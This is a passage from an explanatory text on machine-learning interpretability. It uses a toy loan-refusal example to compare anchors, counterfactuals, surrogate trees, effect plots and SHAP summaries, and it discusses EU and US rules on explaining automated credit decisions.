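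According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), which analyses Anchors on text, the software also looks by default for the shortest rule that is precise enough instead of measuring coverage, because measuring it takes a lot of computation and needs a collection of texts that the user may not have. Shorter rules tend to cover more cases, but some, such as "income above ten million", cover very few.

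### What a rule leaves out

Anna can see that her rule also covers a lower-income applicant with high debt and a blemished history, and that it doesn't cover anyone with a clean history. A list of weights doesn't show which other applicants it applies to. The rule describes both refusals correctly, but it gives no information about the six profiles outside it, so it doesn't show either applicant how to avoid refusal. If both paid off their debt, the rule would stop applying to them. Anna would then get the loan, but the bank would still refuse the lower-income applicant at 0.30.

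Precision also depends on where the random cases come from. Suppose only 4% of high-debt applicants had both the higher income and a clean history. "High debt: refuse" would then have a precision of 96%, which passes the default threshold, and Anchors could stop there. Anna would not learn from this rule that a clean history would have got her the loan.

On complex models, a high precision threshold can leave little coverage. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) tested Anchors on several kinds of tree-based model, and every rule exceeded the precision threshold of 0.95. The rules also had relatively high coverage for single decision trees and random forests. For LightGBM, a more complex model that adds up many trees, the paper's own method had higher coverage than Anchors on every dataset where it could run. But its precision was between 0.8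 and 0.9 on most datasets, so its broader rules were wrong more often. A rule that restates all of Anna's features is perfectly precise, but it applies only to people who share all of them.

A rule also does not rank its conditions. To derive feature weights from Anchors, *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) scores each condition by the share of the dataset that fails it. For Anna, the weights would be 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for history and 0 for income. These weights measure how rare each condition is, not how much it affects her score.

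### LORE adds rules for the opposite decision

LORE, short for local rule-based explanations, returns a rule for the decision that the person received and further rules for getting a different one. Guidotti and colleagues, who also wrote the black-box survey, introduced it in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Generate artificial cases near x with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidates and keeps the best. Some of these cases get the same decision as x from the black box, and the others get a different one.
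2. Fit a small decision tree to these cases, with the black box's decisions as the labels.
3. Follow x from the root of the tree to a leaf. The conditions along the way form the rule.
4. Find paths that lead to a different decision with as few changes to x as possible. These are the counterfactual rules.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the artificial cases as a balanced set. Balance matters because if 99 of 100 neighbours were refusals, a tree could be 99% accurate by refusing everyone, with no path to an approval.

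Fitted to all eight loan profiles, a standard tree splits first on income and then, for higher-income applicants, on debt and history (in either order). If debt comes first, Anna's path reads "income of at least 40,000, high debt, no clean history: refuse". She also gets two counterfactual rules, each one change away:

- income of at least 40,000 and low debt: approve
- income of at least 40,000, high debt and a clean history: approve

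LORE's rule for Anna's refusal covers half as many profiles as the anchor because her path must pass through the income split, although income makes no difference to applicants with high debt and a blemished history. But the income condition is useful in the counterfactual rules, because neither would work for someone with the lower income.

LORE's rules only have to agree with its surrogate tree, so a counterfactual rule can predict an approval that the bank's model would not give. Anchors avoids this by testing its rules on the black box. LORE's users can do the same by querying the model with the changed case before they rely on the rule.

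### Counterfactual explanations, from one change to several

Anna may not need a rule at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people the closest changed case that would have led to the outcome they wanted. They intended this to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The changed case x′ is the solution to

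min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures the size of the change. In practice, the search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. Otherwise a 1,000-euro change in income would count a thousand times as much as one missed payment.

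Low debt (0.55) or a clean history (0.70) would get Anna the loan. Both changes are the same distance from her current case, but with a target of 0.5 the formula ranks low debt first because 0.55 is closer to the target. With a target of 0.7, it would rank the clean history first. The formula does not account for how easily Anna could make either change.

One way to avoid this arbitrary choice is to show several options. Mothilal and colleagues developed DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) for this purpose in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). For a set of k changed cases c₁ to cₖ, DiCE minimizes a loss that *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes as

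(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The yloss term penalizes cases that miss the desired outcome, dist penalizes large changes, and the last term rewards diversity among the cases. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix with entries 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two cases, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + dist(c₁, c₂))², which is 0 if the cases are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

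Suppose Anna asks for two options, and distance is the number of features that differ. "Low debt" and "clean history" differ from each other in two features, so their diversity is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and each is one change away from Anna. If we replaced "clean history" with "low debt and a clean history", the diversity would fall to 0.75 and the average distance from Anna would rise to 1.5. The first pair is more diverse and closer to Anna, so DiCE would show her that pair.

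DiCE can also work with queries alone. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) lists three search algorithms in the software: random sampling, a lookup among training cases, and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm did substantially better than the other two in preliminary tests.

DiCE usually finds changes that work. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that, with default settings, all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two lending datasets, although the share fell as low as 68% on hospital triage data. But the changes can be very large. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compared DiCE with the paper's own method, which leads a person to the desired outcome through a series of small steps. On credit card data, DiCE's changes had an average length of about 35 for a logistic regression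 and 20 for a random forest, compared with about 7 and 4 for the stepwise method. Some of DiCE's changed cases were also unlike any in the data, so a real person might have no way to reach them.

### Changes that a person can make

A correct counterfactual can still be useless if it requires a change the person cannot make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an applicant who cannot become younger but could cancel some credit cards. A search can lock features such as age, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) also adds penalties for implausible cases and for changing many features at once. But some limits depend on the person. A blemish on Anna's credit history may take years to disappear, but she might clear her debt in a month if a relative helps,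 which the bank wouldn't know unless it asked.

These methods also search the trained model, which has no information about how one change in a person's life causes another. Suppose Anna sells a rental flat to pay off her debt, and the lost rent takes her income below 40,000. The counterfactual is correct that her file would score 0.55 with low debt and everything else unchanged. But because her income has also fallen, her new file scores 0.30, lower than the 0.35 she started with.

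Anna's circumstances or the bank's policy may also change while she pays down her debt. Low debt would put her only 0.05 above the cut-off, and a clean history 0.20 above it. If the bank raised its cut-off to 0.60 in the meantime, low debt would no longer be enough.

When several changes are equally small, someone has to decide which ones to show. A bank that showed Anna only the clean history would give her a true explanation but leave out the option she could act on sooner. DiCE reduces this problem, but with dozens of features there may be far more options than anyone would read.

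Counterfactuals don't rank causes either. Either change alone would get Anna the loan, so they give no basis for choosing high debt or her history as the main reason for the refusal. Neither option includes income, although it adds 0.25 to her score and both options depend on it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* derives weights from DiCE's counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changes. For Anna's pair, the weights are 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for history and 0 for income, the same as those converted from her anchor. The paper's weights changed little when DiCE ran with a different diversity setting (all correlations were above 0.96), but stable weights can still omit a feature that the decision depends on.

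Anchors and counterfactuals therefore give different information about the same refusal. The anchor shows that high debt and a blemished history were together sufficient for it, while the counterfactuals show that each was also necessary, in the sense that Anna would have got the loan without it.

### What EU law requires for one person

In the leading EU case on explaining automated decisions, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. A court-appointed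 expert thought she should get much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year for comparison.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that CK is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. In effect, the explanation must be faithful. Its scope is mainly local. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her.

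The court did not prescribe a format, but it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It added that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Anna's two counterfactuals come close to such an account, as would a well-worded summary of how her score changes with each feature. The judgment permits this kind of answer but does not require it.

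A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just because its model is a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Some earlier rulings had required less. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the aggregate weights, which apply to all cases. Anna could not learn from this global explanation that a clean history would have got her the loan. Aggregate weights alone seem unlikely to meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the result.

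The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) sets a more specific rule for consumer loans. National law must give applicants a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of their credit assessment if it involves automated processing, so the right also applies when a bank employee makes the final decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, but the directive leaves the format open. Applicants can also give the lender their point of view and ask for a review. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

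Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He wants lenders to justify refusals the way judges justify rulings, with facts, law and argument rather than an account of the brain activity behind the decision. Anna would probably find this easier to contest than a list of Shapley values. But a lender could write a good justification that has little to do with why the model refused her, so the justification would still need to be based on a faithful explanation of the model's decision.

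### Article 86 of the AI Act

Besides credit decisions, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made with high-risk AI systems in employment, education, access to essential services and other listed areas. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation from the organization that used the system if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

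The main elements of a decision are local. The system's role is more general, and an organization could probably describe it in the same words to everyone. Article 86 does not mention weights, rules or counterfactuals. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring because the consumer credit directive already provides that right.

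An amendment of July 2026 has made it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The article therefore seems to apply from the Act's general starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page gives as 2 August 2026. But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and for the uses that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2 December 2027. Until then, a person may have a right to an explanation but no settled way to show that the system counts as high-risk.

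High-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the amendment, the Act applies to operators of these systems only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### US rules on reasons for refusing credit

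US law is more specific about format. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just tell them that they failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The explanation is local in scope, and its format is a short list of factors without weights or advice. Anna's notice might read "level of debt; credit history".

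The commentary allows more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose the bank uses Shapley values as the points. With all applicants as the background, Anna's largest negative value is for history (−0.131), followed by debt (−0.100). The only profile just above the cut-off scores 0.55 and differs from hers only in having low debt. With that profile as the background, debt gets −0.20 and history gets 0, so the notice would no longer list her credit history.

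## Explaining the whole model with trees, rule sets and effect curves

The bank's executive wants to know how the loan model treats applicants in general, so Anna's anchor and counterfactuals are of little use. The executive could instead use a global surrogate, such as a tree or a set of rules, or a curve that shows how the average output changes with one feature. Both summarize a very large number of decisions in a few lines, so they may be wrong about a whole group of people without anyone noticing.

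### TREPAN grows a tree from queries

To build a global surrogate tree, an investigator labels cases with the black box and grows a tree on the labels, as LORE does near a single case. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data because each split divides the cases, leaving very few for the lowest splits. Someone who can query the model can always generate more cases. Craven and Shavlik (1996) did this with TREPAN, the method in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They applied it to neural networks, but it would work on other models too because it needs only queries.

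1. Query the network on every training case and keep its answers as labels.
2. Pick the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. The score for leaf n is reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach that leaf, generate more at random that satisfy every condition on the path to it, and query the network for their labels.
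4. Find the yes/no test that best separates the labels, then try to extend it into an m-of-n test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when nearly all the cases there very probably have the same label, and stop altogether at a size limit (15 splits in the experiments).

Suppose the first split for the loan model is on income. The bank refuses all lower-income applicants, so their leaf already has perfect fidelity. Half of the profiles reach the other leaf, where "approve" is right for three in four. Its score is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so TREPAN would split it next. With the test "at least one of low debt and a clean history", the tree would reproduce all eight decisions with two splits.

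On real data, the match was less complete. The table gives percentages on test cases and, for comparison, includes trees that the C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
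| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The TREPAN trees were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5. Oddly, the promoter tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network it was supposed to explain.

TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately when it generates cases, so it can produce unrealistic combinations, as LIME and SHAP do. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and, at each leaf, samples new cases from those clusters that meet the conditions leading to the leaf. Its trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all 12 combinations of task and model tested. The margin was often small, but for a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, the F1 score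 (which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) was 0.900, against 0.818 for CART.

A surrogate tree can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. Bastani and colleagues extracted one from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rated people as low risk if they had one of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice about their diabetes risk. If a clinic used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw care from the people it was helping. The team confirmed that the forest had the same pattern, which is a sensible check for any surprising branch. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score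 of 0.24, but that doesn't matter when the aim is to find out what a model has learned.

### Whose cases the tree gets wrong

Higher fidelity usually requires a bigger tree. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) used decision trees to imitate a nearest-neighbour model of credit risk, which classifies people by their similarity to past cases. A tree with 111 nodes matched the model on 94% of cases, and a perfect match took 353 nodes, but few executives would read even the smaller tree. These match rates may also be too high, since the authors don't mention testing the trees on separate cases.

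The executive's crude rule, "approve if income is at least 40,000", is a surrogate tree with a single split. Its fidelity of 87.5% is less impressive given that refusing everyone would achieve 62.5%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a measure that similarly compares local surrogates with a simple reference predictor.

The tree is wrong only about applicants with Anna's profile, but for them its fidelity is zero. If only one applicant in a hundred had this profile, the tree's overall fidelity would rise to 99%, but it would still be wrong about all applicants with the profile.

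A different surrogate, "approve if at least two of the three features are favourable", has the same 87.5% fidelity as the one-split tree, so fidelity cannot be used to choose between them. The rule predicts Anna's outcome correctly but wrongly approves lower-income applicants with low debt and a clean history, whom the bank refuses at 0.30. The tree implies that debt and history are irrelevant, while the rule implies that the three features are interchangeable.

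One improvement is to report fidelity for each leaf, as Di Castro and Bertini's software does. *ReasonX* defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction as the leaf. In the one-split tree, the "refuse" leaf has a fidelity of 100% and the "approve" leaf 75%. An executive would then know which leaf to distrust, but not that all its errors concern one kind of applicant.

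This matters to anyone using a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. The loan model approves half of the profiles with a clean history and a quarter of those without one. The one-split tree approves half of both, so an auditor who looked only at the tree would find no difference. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that when two groups have different approval rates, the gap under the surrogate differs from the gap under the black box by the difference between the surrogate's mean errors for the two groups. Here the tree's approval rate is 25 percentage points too high for applicants without a clean history and correct for the others, so the gap disappears.

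Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how much fidelity varies between groups on real data, using small trees and additive models (which sum one curve per feature) as global surrogates. The gap was largest for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-affected racial group was 13.5 percentage points below average with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. On the other three datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and re-arrest, no group was more than 1.5 points below average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and giving each group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reliably reduce the gap. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which covers six post-hoc methods, found such disparities more likely when the model being explained is complex and non-linear.

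Reporting fidelity by group takes little effort and would have revealed the law school problem. But someone has to choose the groups first, and an auditor who broke the results down by sex and race might never look at higher-income applicants with high debt and a blemished history.

### A new sample can produce a different tree

Tree algorithms choose one split at a time and never revise earlier ones, so a small change in the data can alter an early split and everything below it. Surrogate trees have the same problem because the generated cases differ from run to run. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), Zhou, Zhou and Hooker warn that some published surrogate trees may reflect the sample more than the model. At each split, they test whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice, and generate more cases until it would.

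Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to whole trees and other surrogates. To be confident that the best candidate would beat a given rival again, they need a number of cases

n > 2 z² σ² / d²

where d is the average difference in error between the two candidates, σ is how much that difference varies from case to case, and z depends on the risk one accepts (1.64 for a 5% risk). If the difference is half as large, it takes four times as many cases to settle. When two candidates are exactly equal, no number is enough. This happens in the loan model, where a tree that splits on income can check debt or history next and reproduce every decision either way. The method therefore has an upper limit on sample size, at which it picks whichever candidate is ahead.

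They tested this by extracting a small tree from the same random forest 100 times, changing only the random seed. With 1,000 generated cases, the most common tree structure appeared in 44% of runs on mammography data and 11% on breast cancer data. With up to 100,000 cases, these shares rose to 100% and 94%. The older extraction method of Bastani and colleagues was less stable. With 20,000 samples, two trees it extracted from the diabetes forest had the same test at 67% of their nodes on average, compared with 25% for an earlier algorithm.

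Sample size is thus a serious but largely solvable problem for small trees. But even a perfectly repeatable tree can be inaccurate. *φ-Table* (2025) found that surrogates on two datasets had stable coefficients but only moderate fidelity, and recommends reporting both stability and fidelity.

### Rule sets for subgroups that the user chooses

A tree first splits on whatever best separates the decisions, which may not be what the reader cares about. MUSE, the method Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) present in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, lets the user choose. It produces rules on two levels. The outer conditions define a subgroup, and the inner if-then rules describe what the black box does within it.

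Suppose the executive wants to know how credit history affects decisions. A two-level explanation of the loan model could be:

| Subgroup | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean history | income of at least 40,000 | income below 40,000 |
| No clean history | income of at least 40,000 and low debt | income below 40,000, or high debt |

This explanation is correct for all eight profiles, and Anna's refusal is easy to find in the second row. If the executive had named income instead, the subgroups would be the two income levels, and the rules inside them would use debt and history.

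To build such a set, MUSE starts from a large pool of candidate conditions and picks the rules R that maximize

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

The weights λ set the importance of each term. The terms reward

- fewer conditions in total (f₁)
- fewer features that appear in both the outer and the inner conditions (f₂)
- fewer cases that satisfy more than one rule (f₃)
- more cases that satisfy at least one rule (f₄)
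- fewer disagreements with the black box (f₅).

MUSE also imposes hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 7 conditions in any outer or inner part, and 5 subgroups. When the user names some features, MUSE restricts the outer conditions to those features, and f₂ discourages the inner rules from reusing them.

The aims conflict even in the loan model. For higher-income applicants, the rules "approve if debt is low" and "approve if history is clean" are as short as possible, but an applicant with low debt and a clean history satisfies both. Changing the second rule to "approve if debt is high and history is clean" removes the overlap but adds a condition. The choice between the two versions depends on the weight given to each aim.

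Finding the best rule set exactly is too hard, so MUSE uses a local search that Lakkaraju and colleagues prove will reach at least about a fifth of the best possible total. This guarantee is weaker than it seems because an empty rule set, which has no conditions, overlaps or disagreements, already gets the maximum on four of the five terms.

On a neural network trained to diagnose depression from about 33,000 people's records, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. This is a clear improvement, but the rules are still long and disagree with the network for about one person in five.

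MUSE can also miss small groups. The disagreement term counts every case equally, so errors on a rare group add little to it, and the experiments excluded any condition that fewer than 1% of cases met. The user can help by naming the right feature, but only if they already suspect it.

### Effect curves and what they average away

An executive who cares about a single feature may prefer a curve to a set of rules. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to the same value v in every case, queries the model, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

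PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, oᵢ)

where oᵢ stands for all the other features of case i. If we give all eight loan profiles a blemished history, their average score is 0.325. With a clean history it is 0.500. The difference is the familiar average of 0.175, which hides the split between 0 for lower incomes and 0.35 for higher ones.

The average also depends on who applies. It equals 0.35 times the share of applicants with the higher income, so if that share rose from a half to three quarters, the effect shown on the plot would grow to about 0.26. An executive who compared plots from two different years might conclude that the model had become stricter about credit history when only the applicants had changed.

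Averages can even hide a relationship that changes direction within a subgroup. In the diabetes data of Bastani and colleagues, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk overall (+0.008), but the correlation was negative (−0.098) among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the features in that part of their tree ranked in the forest's top 40 by a standard measure of overall influence.

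An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot uses the same queries but draws a separate line for each case. For the loan model, the lines for lower-income applicants are flat, at 0.10 and 0.30. The lines for higher-income applicants rise, Anna's from 0.35 to 0.70 and the other from 0.55 to 0.90. The plot shows that history affects the model's output for some applicants and not for others, and colouring the lines by income would show why. With thousands of applicants, the lines are hard to tell apart, so analysts usually plot a sample.

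Both kinds of plot also rely on unrealistic cases. If a larger loan model used age and exact income, computing partial dependence at an income of 100,000 would mean assigning that income to every applicant, including the 18-year-olds.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this problem. The method divides the range of incomes into intervals. For each interval, it takes only the applicants whose incomes already fall there, changes their incomes from the bottom of the interval to the top, and averages the change in score. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. If the average changes are +0.10 from 40,000 to 50,000, +0.04 from 50,000 to 60,000 and +0.01 from 60,000 to 70,000, the curve is 0.15 higher at 70,000 than at 40,000.

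ALE still averages, so opposite effects within an interval can cancel out. Each step also describes different people, so a rise of 0.15 in the curve between incomes of 40,000 and 70,000 doesn't mean that any one person's score would rise by that much. A yes/no feature has only one step, and for the eight loan profiles ALE again gives 0.175 for credit history.

The average effects can also serve as a surrogate. Their sum is the same line that LIME fits with a flat kernel, and its scores lead to the model's decision for all eight profiles, a fidelity of 100%. However, the surrogate raises lower-income applicants' scores for a clean history, even though a clean history never helps them in the model.

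### The case for replacing the black box

Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, sees little value in repairing surrogates. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody can be sure which, she argues, people cannot trust the explanations or, therefore, the black box. A surrogate also leaves two models to troubleshoot instead of one. In one of her examples, the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the re-arrest score, found that race had an effect beyond age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so race may matter in the linear surrogate without mattering in COMPAS. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

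She suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), predicts that black boxes would rarely or never be used for such decisions if deployers had to prove that no interpretable model performed nearly as well.

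The loan model supports part of this argument. Once the bank has a small tree that reproduces all eight decisions, it could use the tree and retire the black box. But some wrong explanations are not enough reason to distrust them all. When a surrogate gives the wrong output for a known case, people can see the mismatch and reject its explanation of that case. For example, the one-split tree approves Anna, whom the bank refused. Surrogates that give the right output for the wrong reason, like the additive one above, are more dangerous. Rudin's objection is also weaker against explanations that make narrower claims. Anna's ICE line is exactly right because it describes only what would happen to her score.

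Her proposals depend on whether a readable model can be as accurate, which varies by task. In the experiments of Craven and Shavlik, replacing the network with its TREPAN tree would have cost between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points of accuracy. Those were 1990s methods, and Rudin objects to comparing old tree algorithms with modern networks. Her three-rule re-arrest model came from a newer algorithm, CORELS, which finds the rule list with the lowest value of

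share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible rule list for the re-arrest data in under a minute.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that solvers for optimal trees and rule lists could also build surrogates if users replaced the true answers with the black box's outputs. A bank that can fit an optimal surrogate can therefore also fit the same kind of model directly to its repayment records and compare the accuracy. The surrogate may not be accurate enough to replace the black box. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network could miss the gains that made the network better than simpler models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly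 on the data. TREPAN's trees, however, were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, so the bank would have to try both the surrogate and the directly trained model.

More recently, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that on tabular data, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly when datasets are small, but boosted trees generally beat deep networks. Boosted trees add up many trees and are harder to read than a single one. A readable model therefore has to match the accuracy of boosted trees as well as that of neural networks.

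### The defence of post-hoc explanation in medicine

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps doctors predict what the system will do, make more accurate decisions and justify them.

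Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of a black-box model. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat-maps of the areas that had influenced the model. The heat-maps made them more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues also report experiments in which explanations made people and models perform worse together, or made people more inclined to defer to the model. They also report that one method produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. They recommend countermeasures, such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's.

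The X-ray result is good evidence that inexact explanations can help. It is weak evidence against Rudin, because the study compared the black box with and without heat-maps, and did not compare it with an interpretable model. The result also concerns local explanations of images, a field where she accepts that deep learning is much more accurate. It does not show that a doctor or loan officer would make better decisions with a surrogate tree.

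Hatherley and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison with human experts also has a limit. They imagine a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about how it would change their own role. Lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision.

For loans, Rudin has the stronger case. The data are tabular, the stakes are high, and her milder proposal would only require a bank to train a readable model and publish how well it performs. A hospital that uses a neural network to analyze X-rays may have no equally accurate readable model. It can still test whether the explanations improve its radiologists' decisions, and the mixed results in medicine suggest that it should test each tool.

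## From single decisions to groups and the whole model

The bank's executive could also use explanations of individual decisions to understand the loan model as a whole. The executive could average the explanations' numbers, pick a few explanations to read in full, merge their rules, or group applicants for whom a feature has the same effect.

### Averaging Shapley values

The simplest summary is the mean absolute SHAP value. To get it, an analyst computes every applicant's Shapley values, drops the signs, and averages the results for each feature. The table compares Anna's values with this summary and two signed averages, treating the eight loan profiles as equally common.

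| | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +0.169 | −0.100 | −0.131 |
| Mean absolute value, all profiles | 0.2125 | 0.100 | 0.0875 |
| Mean signed value, all profiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean signed value, refused profiles | −0.136 | −0.020 | −0.026 |

Debt ranks above credit history overall but below it for Anna, and both rankings are correct. History's value has a magnitude of 0.131 for applicants with the higher income and 0.044 for the others, while debt's is 0.100 for everyone. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of applicants. If more than four sevenths of them had the higher income, history would rank above debt, even with the same model.

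Mean absolute values show how far each feature typically moves scores away from the average. They don't show the direction, or which applicants the feature affects most. Keeping the signs doesn't help when averaging over everyone, because the positive and negative values cancel out. (This always happens if the features are independent and the same cases serve as the background.)

Signed averages are more useful for a subgroup. The refused profiles score 0.1825 below the overall average, and income accounts for about three quarters of that gap. But if the bank told all five refused applicants that income was the main reason, it would be wrong about one of them, Anna, whose income counts in her favour.

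An analyst can avoid averaging by plotting every applicant's value as a dot. RBC Borealis' *Explainability II* discusses a plot in which high values of one feature, NOX, raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, which neither kind of average would reveal. But plotting doesn't correct the individual values. In the loan model, lower-income applicants with a clean history get a value of +0.044 for that history, though it makes no difference to their scores. The value is positive because specifying their clean history raises the average score while their income is still unknown.

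None of these summaries shows whether a feature makes the model more accurate. RBC Borealis describes measuring this by shuffling the feature's values among the cases and checking how much the accuracy falls. If several features carry the same information, shuffling one may reduce accuracy only slightly, so each can look unimportant even when the model depends heavily on them together.

### Picking a few cases to read in full

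When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they also proposed showing people a small number of complete explanations. Their method for choosing them, submodular pick, has four steps:

1. Explain many cases with LIME and record the size of every weight.
2. Give each feature j an importance Iⱼ, the square root of the sum of its weight sizes over all the cases.
3. Pick the case whose explanation covers the most importance, where an explanation covers a feature if it gives it a non-zero weight.
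4. Keep adding the case that covers the most importance not yet covered, up to the number of cases that the person has time to read.

"Submodular" means that each additional case contributes less as the selection grows, so picking one case at a time always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

In the loan model, LIME with a narrow kernel gives all three features non-zero weights for any higher-income applicant. Anna's explanation alone therefore covers all three, and adding another case doesn't increase coverage. The executive could read it without learning that history is irrelevant for lower-income applicants, because submodular pick doesn't count a familiar feature as new when its effect is different.

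### Merging local rules

Rules are easier to combine than weights because their conditions show which applicants they cover. According to *CFIRE* (2025), which builds global rule sets from feature attributions, the creators of Anchors also tried selecting several local rules to describe a whole model. For the loan model, two anchors together cover exactly the five refused profiles: "high debt and no clean history: refuse" and "income below 40,000: refuse".

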